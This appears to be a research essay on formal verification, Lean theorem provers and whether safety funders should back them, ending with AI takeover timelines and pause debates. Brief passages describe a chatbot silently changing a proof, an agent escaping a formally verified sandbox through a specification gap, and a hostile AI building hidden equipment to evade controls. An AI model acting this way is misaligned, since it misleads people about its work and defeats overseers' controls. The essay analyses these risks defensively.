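In a post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

A computer can answer the second and third questions, and rechecking the proof with several kernels largely answers the fourth. The first needs somebody who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

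Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think any of the papers would fail the tests. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel catches.

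Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions it depends on take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all. He thinks the proof's success is the best evidence that they are right. If the list left out a group, the theorem would be false and the kernel would reject any proof. But if the list included an extra group, the theorem would still be true, so success doesn't rule out every error.

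A statement can also be short and misleading. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simplified version looks like this:

```lean
theorem fake_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (_ : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
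  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The last condition holds whenever p + q is at most n, although it appears to require that they be equal. This is because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. For n = 20, the primes 3 and 3 pass because 6 − 20 = 0. All six kernel checks correctly accepted Karazoupis's version, because the theorem as written is true. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, the primes 3 and 3 passed for every one, though they add up to only one of them, 6.

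A Lean theorem can match the paper's theorem while the two proofs differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to turn this argument into Lean:

```
claim:        x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1
wrong proof:  x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²
correct:      x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1)
```

The wrong factorisation gives −1 when x = 0, while the polynomial gives 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation without saying so, and Lean accepted its proof. The claim is therefore true, but the person's argument for it is wrong.

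Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, whereas the closest Lean theorem uses five. The Lean version is therefore weaker, but it is enough for the formal proof. The researchers accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but say that Lean hasn't checked the written proof. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

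They also prove that resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether any program halts. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show that a typical paper is hard to translate. A mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative lemma should check the written argument. The mismatch matters much less for verified software, because the protection comes from the theorem about the code. Even many errors in an English explanation of the theorem's proof wouldn't make the code less safe.

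### Which gaps better provers can narrow

Better provers help most where the trusted part is itself a program. People can verify a kernel, and they can avoid trusting a compiler by proving properties of its output. But provers can't replace the experiments needed to confirm that memory chips keep their values.

A prover can help people notice that they have specified something other than what they wanted, although it can't determine what they wanted. They can test a specification that may be too weak by asking for an absurd program that meets it, such as the sorting function that always returns an empty list. They can also test a theorem that may be misstated by trying to derive an obvious consequence from it. The fake Goldbach theorem, for example, doesn't help prove that 20 is the sum of two primes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends testing specifications with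 random inputs, much as engineers test programs.

Two people can also write specifications separately and use a prover to show that the two versions are equivalent. This catches a slip by one author but not a misunderstanding they share. If both believed that FrodoKEM always stores two bits per number, their specifications would agree but be wrong. None of this reduces the number of specifications people need to read, which is likely to grow as proofs take less effort.

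### How common are these failures?

A single case shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. People also publish the interesting failures and rarely write about specifications that turned out to be fine.

Counts of failures also need careful interpretation. *SaltBench* (2026) sorted 30 failed attempts at verified programming and attributed 17 to human-written specifications that were too loose. One of these specifications set no requirements for lists with fewer than two numbers. But the study counted attempts, and up to six attempts used the same specification, so as few as three bad specifications could account for all 17 failures. The figure also excludes successful attempts.

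*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems, including statements that are true only because their conditions can never hold. For example, "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes above 2. Benchmark builders often translate problems in bulk, so these collections probably contain more errors than the specification of an encryption library that several experts have read.

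*The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, describes asking Buzzard's questions about the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Finding no kernel problems in 26 files is compatible with a true rate of such problems as high as about 11%, at the 95% confidence level, and one website is not a representative sample. Still, this small comparison suggests that overclaiming is the more common problem.

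The number of known kernel bugs depends on how hard people look for them. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its whole release history. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two in Lean 4, and they credit GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find the first. Breitner attributes the spike to stronger AI models, but has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. This is one expert's experience, and a successful exploit might go unnoticed, but it gives no reason to think that false theorems are common in ordinary use.

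### From a parser to an AI that never harms anyone

In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose a way to use AI without having to trust it. The AI writes a program together with a proof that the program is safe. A simple, trusted checker verifies the proof, and the hardware runs only programs whose proofs pass. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. The design software, the DNA-synthesis machine and the drone would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

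The difficulty is what the proof has to establish. Compare the theorem about a parser, a program that reads data in a particular format, with one about an AI:

```
parser:  for every input d smaller than 64 MB,
         the program exits normally on d

AI:      for every situation s that the AI might meet,
         nothing it does in s harms anyone
```

The parser's inputs are strings of bytes, and the processor's manual describes what each instruction does to them. "Exits normally" has an exact meaning. The situations in the second theorem include people, buildings, weather and other computers, and somebody would have to define harm and model how each action leads to it. The same advice from an AI might be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another.

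A 2024 online forum post criticizing such proposals argues that they confuse a model with the world. NASA engineers used a formal tool to check the logic of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain design errors but not a torn parachute or a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

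Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. According to the critique, predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Living things are also hard to measure. Mapping one cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a complete map at that resolution would need around a million times as much. The critic also expects AI to become dangerous before it can solve these problems.

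Some supporters of related proposals would accept a proof that harm is improbable. The critic answers that even a small chance may be too much when someone is trying to cause harm. Suppose a DNA machine wrongly approves 1% of dangerous sequences. If the errors are independent, a terrorist who submits 69 dangerous sequences has about an even chance of getting at least one approved (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5).

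Harm is hard to specify even when everything involved is software. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database and happens to trigger an unknown bug there. Proving that this can't happen would require an exact description of every system the program might contact.

### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro, who answered at length, said the plan doesn't depend on proving which DNA sequences are safe. A regulator would decide that and digitally sign the approved sequences, and the machine would make nothing without a signature. That gives a much easier theorem:

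```
for every sequence q,
if the machine makes q, then the regulator has signed q
```

The proof would need only a model of the machine. It would stop a terrorist from ordering smallpox on an ordinary machine, which would be valuable even if the regulator occasionally approved a harmful sequence. People would still have to judge which sequences are harmful, and a better prover wouldn't help them do that.

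The critic also objected that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine they receive is the one described in the proof. Omohundro's answer is hardware that erases its secret keys when it senses tampering. This seems feasible, since banks and phone makers already use simpler versions, but engineers have to test whether the sensor detects a drill.

Omohundro also compared safe AI to bridges. Engineers have tested design rules for bridges, and Lean could certify that a new design follows them. Someone replied that these rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that a saboteur could probably follow every rule and still build a bridge that collapses. Omohundro agreed that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful hostile AI, and argued that this makes stricter rules urgent.

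Another reader asked whether Omohundro thought anyone could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. Omohundro replied that the aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, using software that has no security holes, hardware that leaks no secrets, and chips that limit what an AI can run. This is much less ambitious than proving that an AI never harms anyone, and much closer to what provers did in 2026. Such protection would also leave the AI's own goals unchanged. When the reader pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own equipment somewhere hidden, Omohundro called the issue "potentially huge". For lasting safety, Omohundro has in mind designs that require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and expects the years before it exists to be the most dangerous.

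## Should safety researchers and funders work on theorem provers?

AI companies will keep improving theorem provers whatever safety researchers do. So researchers and funders need to estimate how much the work they do or fund would add to protection, and how much it would speed up AI, beyond what would have happened anyway. They also need to compare it with other uses of their time or money.

### Protection before danger

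The usual framework for such choices is *differential technological development*, which means advancing protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, for example, they could promote vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons.

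Suppose a new kind of attack will arrive in five years and the defence against it in eight, leaving people exposed for three years. If only the defence arrives two years earlier, they are exposed for one year. If both arrive two years earlier, they are still exposed for three years, starting sooner. Bostrom therefore counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them. A better prover could easily be neutral, since attackers and defenders can both use it.

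*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) recommends a similar approach to governments and funders, citing low-emission energy as the precedent. The approach works only if people can predict what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible.

Anders Sandberg distinguishes several kinds of protective technology in *Differential Technology Development*. Some modify the dangerous technology, such as the coded locks that the United States began to put on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Others limit the damage from outside, and others do the same job with less risk, as when solar power replaces coal. A verified web browser limits damage without changing the attacker's AI. Alex Ray's narrow prover would have been a safer substitute for an AI scientist, but that hope faded when general models became the best provers.

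Sandberg thinks the strategy works best when a technology acts directly on the problem, people agree on how to measure success, and engineers can improve something that already exists. It works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. By these criteria, a proof about a particular encryption library is a much better candidate than a stronger prover.

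Sandberg's clearest example is post-quantum encryption, which cryptographers had ready before AI found weaknesses in older methods in December 2026.

Predictions can also go badly wrong. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no use for it. American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber. Even Bostrom's application of the idea looks odd to many safety researchers now. In 2002, he thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could reduce other risks and people would have to face its dangers eventually. For anyone who still believes this, faster AI progress is a benefit of prover work. The rest of this section assumes it is harmful, because people would have less time to prepare.

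Michael Nielsen (2024) describes the underlying problem as aligning society's values and institutions, including the market, with this kind of development. Provers already attract commercial funding, while volunteers maintain many of the libraries that most need proofs, so a donor will probably make more difference by supporting the libraries.

### Capability side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn that safety work can make AI more capable as a side effect, which they call a "capabilities externality". Suppose a model scores 50 on a safety test and 50 on a test of general ability. A team that raises only the safety score to 60 has clearly helped, but a team that raises both scores to 60 may not have, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage.

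They therefore advise researchers to measure both effects and improve the balance between them. More cautious researchers should look for methods that barely affect general ability. For a prover, this would mean testing it on programming, science and planning as well as theorems, which builders seldom do.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer the claim that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the most important problems, replying that plenty of neglected problems don't require this. They add that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build more capable systems and then use them. This argument is stronger for provers now than in 2022, because anyone can pay to use a general model that proves theorems well.

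They are also sceptical of teams that use their good motives to justify racing ahead, since nobody can count on keeping a large lead. But they take seriously the worry that safety work will create false confidence and lead companies to deploy AI sooner. For instance, a laboratory might give an agent more freedom because its sandbox has been formally verified, even though the specification left out a way the agent could escape.

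Hendrycks and Mazeika loosely call the balance a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a funder shouldn't choose projects by this ratio alone, because the project with the highest ratio may not reduce risk the most. Suppose one project removes 10 units of risk and adds 1 by speeding up AI, while another removes 1 unit and adds 0.05. The second has the higher ratio, 20 to 1 rather than 10 to 1, but the first reduces net risk by about nine times as much (9 units rather than 0.95).

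### One team's effect, in hours

The effect of a single team on the pace of AI is usually small. A rough formula is:

```
time by which AI moves forward = w · p · T
```

Here w is the team's share of the world's prover work, p is the share of general AI progress that comes from provers, and T is how long the team works. If w is 1%, p is 10% and T is a year, the answer is 0.01 × 0.10 × 8,760 hours, or about nine hours.

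Both percentages are illustrative, and 10% may well be too high. The earlier calculation gave a gain of about 1.3% if provers help only by saving AI researchers time and proofs take up 5% of that time. With that gain, the team's year of work would move AI forward by just over an hour. Training spillover could make p larger, but nobody has measured how much. The formula also assumes that 1% more work produces 1% more results, which is likely an overestimate in a crowded field.

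The answer changes if the team finds a method that spreads to every laboratory:

| What the team does | Calculation | AI moves forward by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prover work for a year | 1% × 10% × 365 days | 9 hours |
| Makes everyone's prover work 20% more productive, three months before somebody else would have | 20% × 10% × 91 days | 1.8 days |
| Does the same, two years before somebody else would have | 20% × 10% × 730 days | 15 days |
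| Finds a training method that speeds up all AI progress by 5% for a year | 5% × 365 days | 18 days |

We need two more invented numbers to compare this with the protective gain. Suppose that losing a year of preparation raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Nine hours is about a thousandth of a year, so the team's work raises the chance by 0.002 points, or 1 in 50,000. Suppose also that a year of the world's prover work lowers the chance by 0.5 points by making computers more secure. The team does 1% of that work, so it lowers the chance by 0.005 points, or 1 in 20,000. With these numbers, the team does two and a half times as much good as harm.

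The team's size doesn't affect that comparison, because a team ten times as large would do ten times as much harm and ten times as much good. "It's only nine hours" is therefore a poor defence of prover work, since a team's small size limits the good it does as much as the harm. A method that makes everyone's prover work more productive also increases both effects in the same proportion.

Low adoption or a discovery useful far beyond proofs could also reverse the result. The 0.5 points depend on people installing the proved software, and if they install less than 40% of it, the harm is greater than the good. A training method that speeds up all AI progress by 5% for a year adds 0.1 points of risk, 20 times the team's protective gain. A team that finds such a method should think hard before publishing it, but could still release its proofs and specifications.

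The true numbers could differ from these by a factor of ten or more in either direction, but the calculation still helps show what to examine. A funder can't do much about how fast AI progresses worldwide, but can ask whether anyone has agreed to install the software and what the team plans to publish.

### Does a verification score measure safety?

Funders like to see scores improve. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular measures of AI safety reflect anything beyond how capable a model is. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in general ability as progress on safety.

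They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, combined these into a single capability score for each model, which captured 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether each safety test ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

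```
ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))
```

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If a safety test ranks five models in the same order as the capability score but swaps the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

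About half of the safety tests mostly tracked general ability. Scores on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions had a correlation of 81.2% with general ability. Resistance to several kinds of *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had correlations between −28% and −43%, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to trick. The choice of measure could matter as much as the property being tested. Two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1%, because the first also rewards accuracy itself.

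The main analysis doesn't include formal verification. If someone ran the test on verified-programming tasks such as CLEVER or VERINA, the correlation would probably be high, since general models with good tools now do so well on them. A laboratory could then raise its verification score just by training a larger model, and advertising this as progress on safety would be misleading.

But verified software could be valuable even if the correlation were 100%, because the test compares models and security depends on the programs people run. A better measure would count widely installed programs with up-to-date proofs of expert-reviewed security properties. That number doesn't rise automatically when a laboratory releases a better model, because people still have to write and review specifications, install the software and pay to keep the proofs current. Ren and colleagues similarly advise safety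 researchers to focus on problems that will remain as models improve.

A team that builds verification tools can also test the same model with and without its tool, which holds general ability constant. Ren and colleagues support such comparisons but warn that people tend to stop making them once a score becomes popular. They prefer measures that exclude general ability by design.

Applying the test to provers will require many models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared two measures of how safely AI agents behave. The correlation between them was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models. Under one benchmark's scoring rule, a policy of giving every case the same verdict also ranked above five real models that could tell safe behaviour from unsafe.

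### Comparing the options

"Work on theorem provers" covers several activities with quite different side effects:

| Option | Who supports or practises it | Capability side effect | What would be lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train stronger provers | Alex Ray, with reservations; Harmonic and other companies | Probably the largest of the five | Perhaps a few months, since general models keep improving |
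| Write specifications and machine models | Philipp; the forum member who answered Ray | Small, though they can become training tasks | Proofs of the properties that matter most |
| Verify critical software with existing models | Galois; RAND, which funded a test | Very small | Protection for software whose users won't pay for it |
| Formalise alignment theory | *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* | Small at first, but a good theory might improve training | A chance to revive a small and slow field |
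| Restrict access to the strongest provers | Anthropic and OpenAI, for some models and methods | Slows other users more than the laboratory itself | Defenders' head start |

**Training stronger provers.** The best case is a small prover that is excellent at verifying software and poor at everything else. Volunteers could run it on their own computers, and it would add little to capability risk. Goedel-Code-Prover did well against general models that had no tools, which suggests that specialised training can still help.

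However, a funder would be betting that the prover stays narrow and that a general model with good tools doesn't soon make it obsolete. Before paying for a large training run, they could fund a small version of the five-copy training experiment described earlier. If the Lean copy gained no more in other subjects than the remaining copies did, spillover would be less of a worry. If it gained much more, a safety funder should probably not fund this work.

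**Writing specifications and machine models.** In DeepMind's work on Signal, people still had to check the specifications and the processor description, and more money for proofs would have done little to reduce that work. A processor description is reusable, so one careful project could help everyone who wants to verify software for that chip. Companies have little reason to pay for something their competitors can use for free, so these descriptions are good candidates for funding from a donor or a government.

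Specifications also help train AI to some extent, because each one can become a reinforcement-learning task with an automatic reward. But a public library of 10,000 specifications would be tiny compared with the 80 million formal statements that AlphaProof trained on, even if each specification were far better.

Specifications for advanced AI itself are a much riskier investment, since nobody can yet define the harm that a proof should rule out. People who want funding for this should first describe a plausible disaster whose outcome depends on whether some program meets its specification. They could then try to write that specification to find out whether they can.

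**Verifying critical software with existing models** fits Sandberg's criteria best. It acts directly on a known problem, builds on tools that already work, and needs no new training. The main side effect is that AI companies earn a little more from selling access to their models. This option also follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to use capabilities that other people have already built.

A grant will do little good if nobody installs the verified program or its proof goes out of date. Grants should therefore pay for several years of upkeep and go to projects whose maintainers have agreed to take part. The team also needs a plan for reporting the bugs it finds.

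**Formalising alignment theory.** Alignment theorists try to define what it would mean for an AI to have the right goals, or to keep them when it builds a successor. They then try to prove theorems about those definitions. Few people do this, and they have produced little that AI developers can use. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* presents provers as a tool for this work. If provers made proofs almost effortless, a few theorists could explore far more ideas.

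How much theorem provers would help theorists depends on how much of their time goes to proofs. If proofs take up 40% of it, instant proofs would make theorists 67% faster, by Amdahl's law. If proofs take up only 5%, as Bob implies when he complains that the provability oracle would be nearly useless to MIRI, theorists would be about 5% faster. But Amdahl's law could underestimate the benefit, because quick proofs might save theorists from spending months on a bad definition, and general models can also suggest definitions.

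Theorists can try this cheaply with existing models, so it doesn't justify building stronger ones. A bigger doubt is whether theorems about idealised agents would help explain neural networks. If they did, the work could speed up capabilities after all, because a theory of how training produces goals might also help developers train more capable systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried restricting access. Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that restrictions tend to last when a technology needs large, visible and expensive facilities, few people want it, and one authority can make and enforce the decision. Restrictions on cheap, portable technologies that many people want tend to fail. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but software was too easy to copy.

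It is fairly easy to restrict a frontier model on a company's own servers for a while, but not a small prover that people can download. A model as small as AlphaProof's can run on an ordinary laptop, although AlphaProof's search took much more computing power.

Restrictions also require every developer to hold back. If ten developers could release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 90% chance of deciding not to, the chance that nobody releases one is only 35%. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps protective projects. If ten funders each have an independent 10% chance of backing a good project, the chance that at least one does is 65%.

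Secrecy also harms defenders. The volunteer who maintains a widely used library needs a strong prover at least as much as a large bank does, but is less likely to be on a company's list of trusted partners. A donor could pay for the volunteer's access to a prover and for someone to help them use it. Restrictions on outsiders also don't slow a laboratory's use of its own prover in AI research.

### If there is very little time

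Paul Christiano, who suggested a version of the theorem-proving box years ago, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, he called for laboratories to pause frontier *algorithmic progress*, or improvements in the methods for building the most capable AI. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that, speaking as a private citizen, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

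According to Patel, Christiano wants the pause to last until laboratories can secure their research secrets and their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) explains that theft would make it harder to stop even after a laboratory discovered that its system was dangerous. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. Waiting for alignment as well could take far longer, because engineers know a lot about protecting computers, but Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

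Under such a pause, researchers could still use existing models to verify a laboratory's security software, which might help to end the pause sooner. But a new way to train provers would often count as algorithmic progress, because the same method might improve general models. It would be strange for a safety researcher to support the pause while working on such a method.

Proofs could cover only part of the security problem. Engineers might prove that a storage system never releases model weights without two people's approval, but a spy could still bribe or deceive both of them. If half the risk of theft comes from software flaws and half from people, perfect verification would remove only the software half.

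Others disagree about whether a pause is wise or possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and believes people can build it safely. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China.

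A funder doesn't have to settle this dispute before paying to verify critical software, which would be useful with or without a pause. When choosing between projects, the expected date of dangerous AI matters more. If dangerous AI is ten years away, there is time for new theory to mature and for verified programs to replace old ones. If it may be one year away, a three-year project will probably finish too late, however good its specifications are. DeepMind's agents took four weeks to verify a test program that uses Signal's library. A funder who accepts Christiano's timing should look for projects of about that length, starting with the software that protects model weights.
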